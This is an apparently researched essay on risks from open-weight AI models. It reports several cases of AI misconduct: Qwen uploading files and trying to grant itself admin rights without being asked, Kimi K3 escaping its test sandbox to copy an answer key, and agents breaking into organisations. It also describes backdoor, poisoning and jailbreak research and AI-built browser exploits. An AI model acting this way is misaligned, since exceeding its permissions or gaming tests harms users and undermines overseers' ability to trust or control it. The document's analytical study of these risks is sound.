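The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* (2026) gives the explanation most outside researchers seem to prefer. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated workplaces and reward them for finishing tasks. If Alibaba's simulations routinely stored files on Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to put files there by default. CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) mentions a related possibility, that data from the training environments remained in the model's training data.

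Several details fit this explanation. VentureBeat looked for the storage location and found nothing there, though the location may have existed during the test. The 64 addresses the model produced in the prefilling tests included Amazon and Microsoft hosts and placeholders. Someone building a secret channel might well make it activate rarely to avoid detection, but would presumably want it to send real data to a working address.

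There is little evidence of anything worse. Cohere published only one record of the original attempt, which ends before the result of the upload call, and nobody has tested other open-weight models in the same environment for comparison. An initially sceptical researcher examined the published records and found strong evidence that Qwen invents suspicious addresses. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* (2026) reports that the same researcher found no sign that Alibaba had planted a backdoor, a hidden feature that gives somebody unauthorised access or control.

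Cohere also has a financial interest, because it sells models to governments that might otherwise use free Chinese ones. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) notes that Cohere used the same post to promote its products and to ask governments whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models on their own computers. But Cohere did release its records and a script for repeating the prefilling tests after developers asked for more evidence, and its co-founder Ivan Zhang acknowledged that Cohere's own models pick up strange habits in training.

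Hosted models do similar things. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's model used 'jailbreak-like instructions' to ignore constraints* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that had worked out an answer with code but had no online source to cite. It uploaded a file to the public internet without asking the user. OpenAI found this during training or evaluation and could change the model on its own servers. Alibaba can publish a corrected Qwen, but it can't install it on the machines of people who downloaded the earlier version.

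That matters less for this kind of fault than for dangerous skills. The fault threatens the user's own files, so most users have a strong reason to update. They can also stop the uploads without changing the weights. Cornelißen recommends blocking an agent's outgoing traffic except to approved destinations, and recording every tool call, including blocked ones. Monitoring the model's written reasoning would not have been enough, since it contained no warning of the upload.

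### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

Blocking network traffic doesn't prevent harm from a model's output. *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* (Willison, May 2025) relays AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that many companies would not use Qwen or DeepSeek even on their own machines. The companies knew that the weights alone can't send anything back to the developer, but because the training data are secret, nobody could rule out that a model would put backdoors into the code it wrote.

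Six months later the security company CrowdStrike reported a similar but milder finding. It gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and varied the details around them, such as who the customer was and where it operated, in 121 ways. It ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not affect the results. It used another language model to judge how secure the code was.

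When the prompt contained no sensitive details, R1 wrote code with serious security flaws about 19 percent of the time. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2 percent. This is an increase of about 8 percentage points, or 43 percent in relative terms, which CrowdStrike described as almost 50 percent. R1 also refused about 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning.

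The Tibet figure is somewhat uncertain because each wording had 250 answers, which gives a rate of 27 percent a margin of error of five or six points either way. A result picked from more than a hundred because it is striking also tends to overstate the real effect. The refusals are harder to explain by chance.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. This would be an ineffective form of sabotage, because nearly three-quarters of the code for the Tibetan customer had no serious flaw. CrowdStrike suggested instead that training R1 to follow Chinese rules on political content had taught it negative associations with certain words, and that these associations affected the code it wrote.

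*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) provides some experimental support for this kind of spillover. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it gave harmful answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions, including the suggestion that AI should enslave humans. The R1 result may be the same effect in the opposite direction, from politics to code, but that is a guess. R1 may instead have learned from worse examples of code associated with those places or groups.

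CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits when customers worry about insecure code. Whatever the cause, a company that tested R1 only on ordinary tasks would have measured the 19 percent rate and had no reason to try the other wordings.

### How somebody can plant a trigger

Neither Qwen's upload attempt nor R1's bad code looks planted, but researchers have shown that such behaviour can be planted. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on examples that paired prompts giving the year as 2023 with secure code, and prompts giving the year as 2024 with code containing a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The trained models followed the same pattern, with the year as the trigger, so anyone who tests them only with 2023 prompts sees only good code.

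They then put models with planted triggers through the usual kinds of safety training, which reward good answers and correct bad ones. The hidden behaviour survived, most persistently in the largest models. Safety training can correct only behaviour that appears during training, and the hidden behaviour may never appear if the trigger doesn't. In one method, they searched for prompts that produced the bad behaviour without the trigger and trained the models to stop responding that way. The models then behaved well on those prompts but just as badly as before on the real trigger, which made them look safer than they were.

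The researchers deliberately built these models to have hidden behaviour, so the experiment shows that such behaviour can persist, but not how often it arises on its own.

Someone other than the developer can also sabotage a model through data poisoning, which means slipping harmful examples into its training text. Developers collect much of that text from the public web, where anyone can post. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested how much poisoned text an attack needs. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a short made-up tag, then random words. A model that learned the connection between the tag and the random words would produce gibberish whenever the tag appeared.

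They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 did not work reliably. This was surprising because researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a certain share of the training text. The largest model was trained on about 22 times as much text as the smallest, so under that assumption poisoning it should have taken around 5,400 documents. The 250 documents made up about 0.00016 percent of its training text.

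The planted behaviour, producing nonsense in response to a tag nobody uses, is a nuisance at worst. Souly and colleagues don't know whether the same number of documents would be enough to plant more complicated behaviour, such as writing flawed code, or to affect models with many more than 13 billion weights. An attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters, and later training on clean text can weaken the effect.

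Poisoned web pages threaten hosted models as much as open-weight ones, but publishing a model's weights gives attackers an easier way to plant hidden behaviour. Anyone can download a respected model, fine-tune it to respond to a trigger, and upload the result as a compressed copy or an improved version. Such a copy is hard to spot because records of where models come from are weak.

The original argument also assumes that a malicious person has to find the dangerous feature or hear about it. Someone who planted the feature knows about it from the start, while everyone else has to search for it.

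### Why the weights don't give it away

Open weights can't be read line by line as open source code can. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next consists of 125 billion numbers (Willison, 2026, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*), and no single number encodes "upload the file". A behaviour depends on how very many weights act together on a particular input. The weights contain the complete model, so a computer can calculate its response to any prompt, but it is hard to know which prompt to try.

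Trying every possible trigger is impractical. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the trigger is three tokens long. There are 125 trillion possible triggers, and a tester who checked a million a second would need about four years. Nobody could finish the search for a longer trigger, or for one that depends on the meaning of a whole conversation.

Detection methods therefore look for side effects of planting a trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) uses two. Models tend to memorise poisoned training examples, so a tester can sometimes get a model to repeat parts of them. A trigger also leaves unusual patterns in the model's internal processing. The paper's scanner collects fragments of memorised text and uses these patterns to rank them. It found about 88 percent of the planted triggers that produced a fixed response,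 with no false alarms on 13 clean models. The search is easier than my four-year example implies, because a planted trigger often works even when part of it is missing.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner only on models with at most 14 billion weights, and it works less well when the trigger produces varied responses. Because it looks for triggers, it may also miss behaviour like Qwen's upload attempt, which has no known trigger, since the same prompt produced a correct rule the next time.

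Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of testing inputs and outputs will reveal. For some simple kinds of model, inspecting the weights doesn't reveal it either. Nobody has shown that this extends to large language models trained in the usual way.

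### Many outsiders searching

Supporters of open weights can answer that public weights allowed outsiders to find both the Qwen and the DeepSeek behaviour. CrowdStrike ran R1 without DeepSeek's filters. Cohere could watch every blocked call in its own environment, and other people could check its records and dispute its interpretation within a day. Users of a hosted model depend much more on what the developer chooses to disclose.

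An experiment at Anthropic gives this answer some support. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. But most developers of open-weight models keep their training data private, so an outsider examining Qwen has more access than the fourth team and less than the other three.

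Finding hidden behaviour through public scrutiny also takes time and depends on who has a reason to look. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, ten months before CrowdStrike's report. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had been out for two months and had millions of downloads. The searches were done by a competitor and a security company, which both had commercial reasons to examine Chinese models. Nobody has the job of examining less famous ones. And if an outsider publishes a planted trigger, attackers can use it against anyone still running the model.

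On balance, public weights make a hidden behaviour more likely to be discovered but harder to remove from every copy. For faults that hurt the user, the better chance of discovery probably matters more, because users will want the fix once they hear of it.

### Copies that nobody watches

A more serious worry is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The most alarming incidents so far have involved hosted models. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Both companies could examine their records and stop the systems involved.

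Someone running an open-weight model at home may keep no records. Hardware is no great obstacle to doing this, since Willison ran compressed copies of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a desktop machine. Many of the exposed machines in the SentinelLABS and Censys survey let the model use tools, which an agent needs to act on other systems. If an agent on one of those machines started working around its restrictions, the owner might never notice it, and no developer would be able to.

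Open-weight models sometimes work around restrictions. In a separate offline test, Qwen tried to set up storage that required administrator rights. When the system denied the request, the model tried to give itself those rights inside an isolated part of the machine. Cohere had not asked it to do anything of the kind. Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, has left its test environment. These incidents are small and fall far short of a system that people can't shut down.

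The main counter-argument is that open-weight models trail the best hosted ones, so hosted models can serve as an early warning here too, as NTIA proposed for dangerous skills. The first model capable of escaping human control will probably be a hosted one, and its developer will run it at a far larger scale than any private user. A private copy also needs computing power to run, and its targets may notice its attacks even if its owner doesn't.

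This is a good reason to watch hosted models most closely today. It is less reassuring about the models people will later download, because they will be less able to act on the warning. OpenAI can pause its own agents after an incident, but nobody can pause thousands of private copies. The lag still gives likely targets some months to strengthen their defences, and developers a chance to test for the behaviour before they publish a model.

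## GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3: what government testers found

Governments now try to measure how many months of warning the lag gives. CAISI, the US testing centre, and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), test models that other organisations release and publish the results. In mid-2026 they examined two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Zhipu AI and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI.

### Before and after the weights came out

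| 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer first releases the model | 13 June | 16 July |
| Weights go public | 16 June | 27 July |
| First official assessment appears | 17 July | 23 July |

CAISI (2026) finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published its results on 17 July. By then, anyone had been able to download the model for a month, based on the release date in Asokan's *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos* (2026). Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had already reported on 25 June that two private companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding software flaws.

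UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment of Kimi K3, appeared on 23 July, before the model's weights were public. Moonshot had first offered the model on its own servers and promised the weights by 27 July, the day Forkast says they came out. The testers could publish their results four days before the release became irreversible only because Moonshot had started with a hosted version. The way Moonshot hosted it limited which tests they could run, and they called the results preliminary.

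### GLM-5.2 against older hosted models

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that the model was similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a hosted model from December 2025, and in cyber security to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

One of the cyber tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model receives a flawed copy of V8 and the fix for the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the percentage of milestones the model reaches, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4, compared with 38.1 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

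Asokan relays a Wall Street Journal report that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos at finding bugs. That report and these scores may both be right, though they seem to conflict, because finding bugs is a separate skill from exploiting them. ExploitBench gives the model the bug and tests what it can do with it.

Zhipu appears to have overstated GLM-5.2's coding ability, which it placed roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test that involves rewriting existing tools in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 on that test and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7, yet the two were about level on public mathematics tests. This is partly because the mathematics tests are too easy to separate them, since both scored above 95 percent. But public questions can also end up in a model's training data. A test the developer has never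 seen avoids that problem, and is probably the most useful thing a government tester can add to what companies publish.

The scores are still minimums. In mathematics, CAISI used a prompt from Zhipu that did little more than tell the model how to lay out its answer. Without it, the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. CAISI did not test a version of the model with its refusals removed. AISI ran its own tests on GLM-5.2 without any special effort to draw out its full capabilities, and thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models as a result. Neither institute reports training the model to be dangerous, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so their results describe GLM-5.2 roughly as Zhipu released it.

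### What GLM-5.2 refused

CAISI asked GLM-5.2 for help with cyber attacks in 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when the testers used published prompts for getting around refusals. CAISI then gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without mentioning harmful intent, and it refused none of them.

SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, also tested GLM-5.2 and found that it refused none of the tasks in offensive cyber security or dual-use biology (biology that can serve both medicine and weapons), according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The two sets of cyber results are compatible if the model refuses mainly because of how a request sounds. In that case, refusals would stop a careless beginner but not a competent attacker, who would leave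 out the motive.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so the results are very weak evidence of whether GLM-5.2 could help anyone make a weapon.

CAISI also tried to hijack GLM-5.2 by hiding malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that the model was processing. None of the 31 publicly known attacks it tried worked. GLM-5.2 resisted new attacks for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as American hosted models.

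### Kimi K3 on two tests

For Kimi K3 the institutes reported one exploit-building test and one simulated network.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score, percent | 24.4 | 32.2 | 76.2 |
| Flaws on which the model gained full control, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps reached in the network attack, of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The decimals come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 by passing many of the early milestones. It did not reach the last one, which lets an attacker hijack the target, on any of the 41 flaws, so the score does not mean that about a third of its attacks succeeded.

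The institutes did not name the American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Mythos Preview had scored only 57.2 in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, so the 76.2 average must reflect stronger models or a different way of running the test. GLM-5.2's score also rose, from 21.4 in that report to 24.4 in the joint assessment, which doesn't explain why. Comparisons within one report are therefore safer than comparisons between the two. The testers had also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters, which the public can't do. The gap between what the public could get from those models and from Kimi K3 was therefore smaller than 44 points, and the public may even have been able to get more from Kimi K3.

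The simulated network, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole chain in one of ten runs. The average across all ten was 17 steps, so the other nine must have averaged about 15.

Kimi K3's one success in ten runs is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. AISI reports that GPT-5.5 completed the same network in three of ten runs and a later version of Mythos Preview in six. Ten runs are too few to distinguish Kimi K3 from GPT-5.5 with any confidence, though the averages over all 32 steps suggest a real gap between Kimi K3 and the best models.

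As with gpt-oss, a low success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. If the true rate is 10 percent, ten independent attempts give about a 65 percent chance of at least one success, although on a real network the failed attempts could alert defenders.

The Last Ones doesn't measure that risk, because it has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alerts. Its designers also deliberately included a route to the target. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems when someone directs it to and gives it initial access. That conclusion is fair, and this capability is a serious threat to small organisations with nobody watching the network.

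AISI has since built a harder test network, Zero Energy, which has security software on its machines and no planted route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (December 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run cost $168. No people or AI systems responded to the attacks, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. All three were hosted OpenAI models, so the results don't show how an open-weight model would do.

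### How AISI measures the lag

AISI estimates the open-weight lag by finding the hosted model that an open-weight model matches and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from tasks a data analyst could do to tasks for specialists with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was released 4.3 months earlier according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). DeepSeek's V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

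On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the security knowledge for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence than the results on the short tasks.

From these results, AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best hosted models, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. It is plausible that the gap has narrowed, but the evidence comes from two recent models, and one of them, V4-Pro, fits the estimate poorly. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not among the best hosted models even then. So V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on that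 test.

CAISI uses a statistical method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)). It then finds the scores that best fit all the results and plots them against release dates. On CAISI's charts, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead should solve it about 91 percent of the time. This method lets CAISI compare models that took different sets of tests, but it treats ability as a single number, so a model that is good at one kind of attack and poor at another gets a score in between. Kimi K3's score was uncertain because it came from ExploitBench alone.

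The estimated lag also depends on which abilities are compared. In May, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier by about eight months across cyber security, programming, science and mathematics, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026). AISI's estimate of five months for the same model covers only the short cyber tasks.

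CAISI put GLM-5.3, which Zhipu launched in August 2026, around four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that it scored where the best hosted models had stood six to seven months earlier. That means April by CAISI's estimate and January or February by Epoch's. The difference matters because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April, and AISI saw in them some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing, so CAISI's estimate puts GLM-5.3 level with the models that made the jump, while Epoch's puts it with the generation before.

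A lag of a few months can also disappear on a particular task. A Security, an Israeli company, tested models on web applications with planted flaws, using its own attack software to supply the leads. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws in every run, more than any of five hosted models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. Attack software that does much of the planning probably favours cheaper models, and the test included no Anthropic models. But attackers can also choose their tasks and software, so an average lag may overstate how long a particular target has to prepare.

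The Decoder suggests one reason Kimi K3 did so much worse at cyber attacks than on general tests. White House adviser Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training a model on Fable's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacks, so those answers would have included few good examples to learn from. If this is right, safeguards on hosted models also slow down their imitators. But GLM-5.2 doesn't fit the theory well. Graphistry suspected it of distillation too, yet in CAISI's comparison it was less far behind in cyber security (about four months) than overall (about six).

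### The answers on GitHub

In August 2026 the American company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had left a test environment. The model was supposed to solve a cybersecurity problem, but it went online instead, copied the test's answer key from GitHub and read out the solution, according to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026).

The test environment was Frontier Security's own, built with Inspect, a free AISI program for running tests, and its network settings allowed connections to GitHub. The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* wrongly described the environment as AISI's. According to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, Frontier Security called the GitHub access a leak in the sandbox, while AISI placed the responsibility with the people who use Inspect.

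Yaron Singer, the company's chief executive, accepted that the environment had a gap but thought Kimi K3's use of it suggested weaker internal guardrails than other models have. Showing that would require testing other models in the same environment with the same gap. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) pointed out that AISI had published research in July showing that every model it tested would sometimes cheat to reach a goal. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had also broken into other organisations' systems that summer, whereas Kimi K3 had not attacked anyone.

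Singer also told Bloomberg that the lack of guardrails makes Kimi K3 "a very good hacking model". This episode doesn't support that claim, because the model found a way to avoid the hacking. It is better evidence that testers need to read the record of what a model did, since otherwise the copied answer would have counted as evidence of skill.

The version that searched for the answers is the one people had been able to download since July (Cyber Security News, 2026). Anyone running it can block its internet access, which is also the remedy for Qwen's upload attempt.

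### What official testing leaves undone

CAISI and AISI test only a handful of models. This makes some sense, because if the strongest open-weight model can't do something dangerous, weaker ones usually can't either. But it misses models that someone has trained for one harmful task, as does testing only base models.

The narrow range of subjects tested is a more serious gap. The joint report on Kimi K3 covers only cyber security, and AISI warns that its lag estimate does not cover other abilities. None of these tests measures uplift, which is how much more harm a person could do with the model than without it. They also provide information only about dangers that the testers already have in mind.

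Testing also needs a stable institution. In an August letter, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on China, complained that CAISI had lost one director after four days and another after three months (Khanna, 2026). He cited reports that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing some assessments, and that it had stopped publishing results on censorship in Chinese models. Khanna is a political opponent of the administration, and CAISI later published an assessment of GLM-5.3, on 17 September, which *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* cites (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Still, an outsider can't tell how many other assessments CAISI has finished but not published.

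Even a prompt and complete assessment would not have stopped either release, because CAISI has no power to regulate, the voluntary American testing programme leaves out open-weight models, and both developers are in China. On 23 July the two institutes reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had not prevented it from attempting attacks, and four days later Moonshot published the weights. Such reports are useful mainly to defenders, who learn roughly what attackers will be able to download and how soon. Zhipu did delay GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August for more safety testing, but it did so voluntarily.

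## GLM-5.3: an open model that finds and exploits software flaws

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The weights came out in late August. Two months later, researchers had used the model to build attacks on a popular browser, and security teams were rushing to repair an unusual run of severe flaws. This case tests more of the five premises at once than any other so far.

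### A skill that grew faster than expected

Zhipu says in its model card for GLM-5.3 that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all of the improvements came from post-training. Zhipu calls the cyber capability "emergent" and writes that it "developed faster than we expected" as post-training increased.

According to Axios, Zhipu deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The gains were largest in the later stages of an attack, where a flaw becomes a working exploit. So Zhipu knew it was building a better flaw-finder but misjudged how good an attacker the model would become. This partly supports the premise of ignorance. It also supports testing, because Zhipu noticed the model's attacking ability before publication, when it could still have withheld the weights.

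| Zhipu's results | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, percent | 77.2 | 84.5 | 78.1 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench score | 24.4 | 54.4 | 40.0 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved of 869 within six hours | 39 | 130 | 120 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 attracted attention for ranking first on CyberGym. All eight models in Zhipu's comparison scored between 77 and 85 percent, so the test barely separates them. On 18 August, noze found GLM-5.3's score only in Zhipu's announcement, not on the public leaderboard. The two exploit-building tests separate the models much better. On both, GLM-5.3 scored above Opus 4.8 and well below the two strongest hosted models.

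Anthropic also ran ExploitBench. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhipu and Anthropic's agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between competitors usually is, because both gain if people think GLM-5.3 is powerful. Zhipu wants customers, and Anthropic wants buyers and governments to worry about free Chinese models. In its 17 September assessment, CAISI, which has no product to sell, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

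Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. If the ExploitBench results are a fair guide, an open-weight model matched it at building exploits less than five months later.

### What the two weeks achieved

According to Zhipu's announcement, parts of which traeai reposted, selected security partners tested GLM-5.3 in controlled settings during the delay. Zhipu then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use and change them with almost no conditions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, in *The Batch*, contrasts this temporary restriction with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

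The delay didn't produce effective safeguards. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic's researchers also made an altered copy of GLM-5.3 that refused less and could still do most ordinary tasks. Zhipu had acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. The model's Hugging Face page has since shown 410,074 downloads in a single month and 37 compressed copies.

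Two weeks' notice could still have helped the partners find and fix some flaws in their own software, but the October incidents showed that it was too short to matter for most organisations.

### Six versions of Firefox

Mozilla publishes security fixes in the source code of its Firefox browser before it ships them to users. Security researchers call this interval the patch gap. During it, anyone who understands a fix can work out which flaw it repairs and attack users who don't have the fix yet.

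*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment at Epoch AI that tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the gap. The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each time, it built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer, including saved passwords, without the visitor clicking on anything. An attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours for each attack, and the fastest took 12. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), the model chose the flaws itself and worked without further help after the first instruction.

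Hosted models could already build working exploits before GLM-5.3. According to Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview built them from eight of 18 recent Firefox fixes. It also built eight from 21 fixes to Windows, whose source code isn't public. Anthropic writes that a shortage of people with the necessary expertise used to be the main obstacle for attackers trying to turn fixes into exploits. If so, GLM-5.3 adds risk by giving that expertise to people who don't have it and couldn't get it from a hosted model whose safeguards work.

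The experiment is good evidence of capability, but it is less alarming than its six-out-of-six success rate suggests. The $1,000 excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. A beginner would have to build something similar or get it from somebody else. The researchers spent about the same amount on Google's Chrome and never broke into it.

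The six successes also weren't independent, because all the attacks on the most recent versions combined a newly fixed flaw with the same unpublished one. The researchers reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. They expect similar attacks to be harder now. They make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome in Epoch's test, but in a separate test by Anthropic, a smaller version combined a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known one into an exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 in computing. The task was easier than Epoch's because the researchers gave the model public information about both flaws, but attackers can also get this information.

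Ament and colleagues met no refusals or other safeguards from Zhipu or any other provider. They had described the work as a security exercise, but say their actions otherwise looked exactly like a real attacker's. Providers are among the few parties that could still notice misuse after a model is released.

### Black October

Five major security incidents became public between 16 and 23 October, and security specialists began to call the month "Black October". The security company Hacktron recounts the incidents in *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*. The table combines its account with Sundararajan's in *Black October*.

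| Incident | Known attacks | AI models named |
|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell: two flaws in PHP, the language behind about 70 percent of websites | Attackers took over 24 firewalls in the US, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea | Hosted OpenAI models and in-house models at the security company Wiz found the flaws; none named in the attacks |
| A flaw in Brotli, compression software in many web servers | The US cyber security agency CISA lists it as exploited, with few public details | None |
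| Four flaws in Plex, a home media server | Attackers installed software that mines cryptocurrency | None |
| A flaw of the highest severity in GitLab, a platform for managing code | None reported | None |
| Weak keys at eMudhra, which issued security certificates for websites | None confirmed | None |

PHP2Shell had the clearest connection to AI. People had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible, but nobody could make one work. In 2026 the company Calif found the flaws using OpenAI's models, in a programme meant to help defenders, and Wiz found them too. Both told the PHP Foundation, but details leaked before the fix was ready.

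Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the official disclosure. The internet company Cloudflare was seeing tens of thousands of attempts within 45 minutes of the disclosure and hundreds of thousands after two hours, according to CNews' *Positive Technologies представила ноябрьский дайджест трендовых уязвимостей* (2026). Most attempts probably failed, because an exploit for this flaw needs adjusting to each target. Two weeks later, Wiz had seen no complete successes in its own data, but in November the security company Check Point reported attacks on organisations in several countries.

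Researchers at the company Dream, who uncovered the firewall attacks, found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' machines. They have no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit, and the signs don't identify a model. When Hacktron tested how long AI models took to adapt the PHP exploit to a new target, the leading hosted models did it within hours, and the open-weight models it tried failed. This is only one test by one vendor, but it counts against the idea that the October attacks depended on open weights.

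Other incidents of the period are no easier to attribute to an open-weight model. OpenAI's hosted models carried out the July break-in at Hugging Face. In the week Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, Dream reported that attackers had used "open-source AI agents" against Taiwan's government. That report comes closest to suggesting a link, but open-source agent software can run on a hosted model, and GLM-5.3's weights weren't yet public. In late October the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals over a suspected theft of billions of dollars, but no account covered here names a model.

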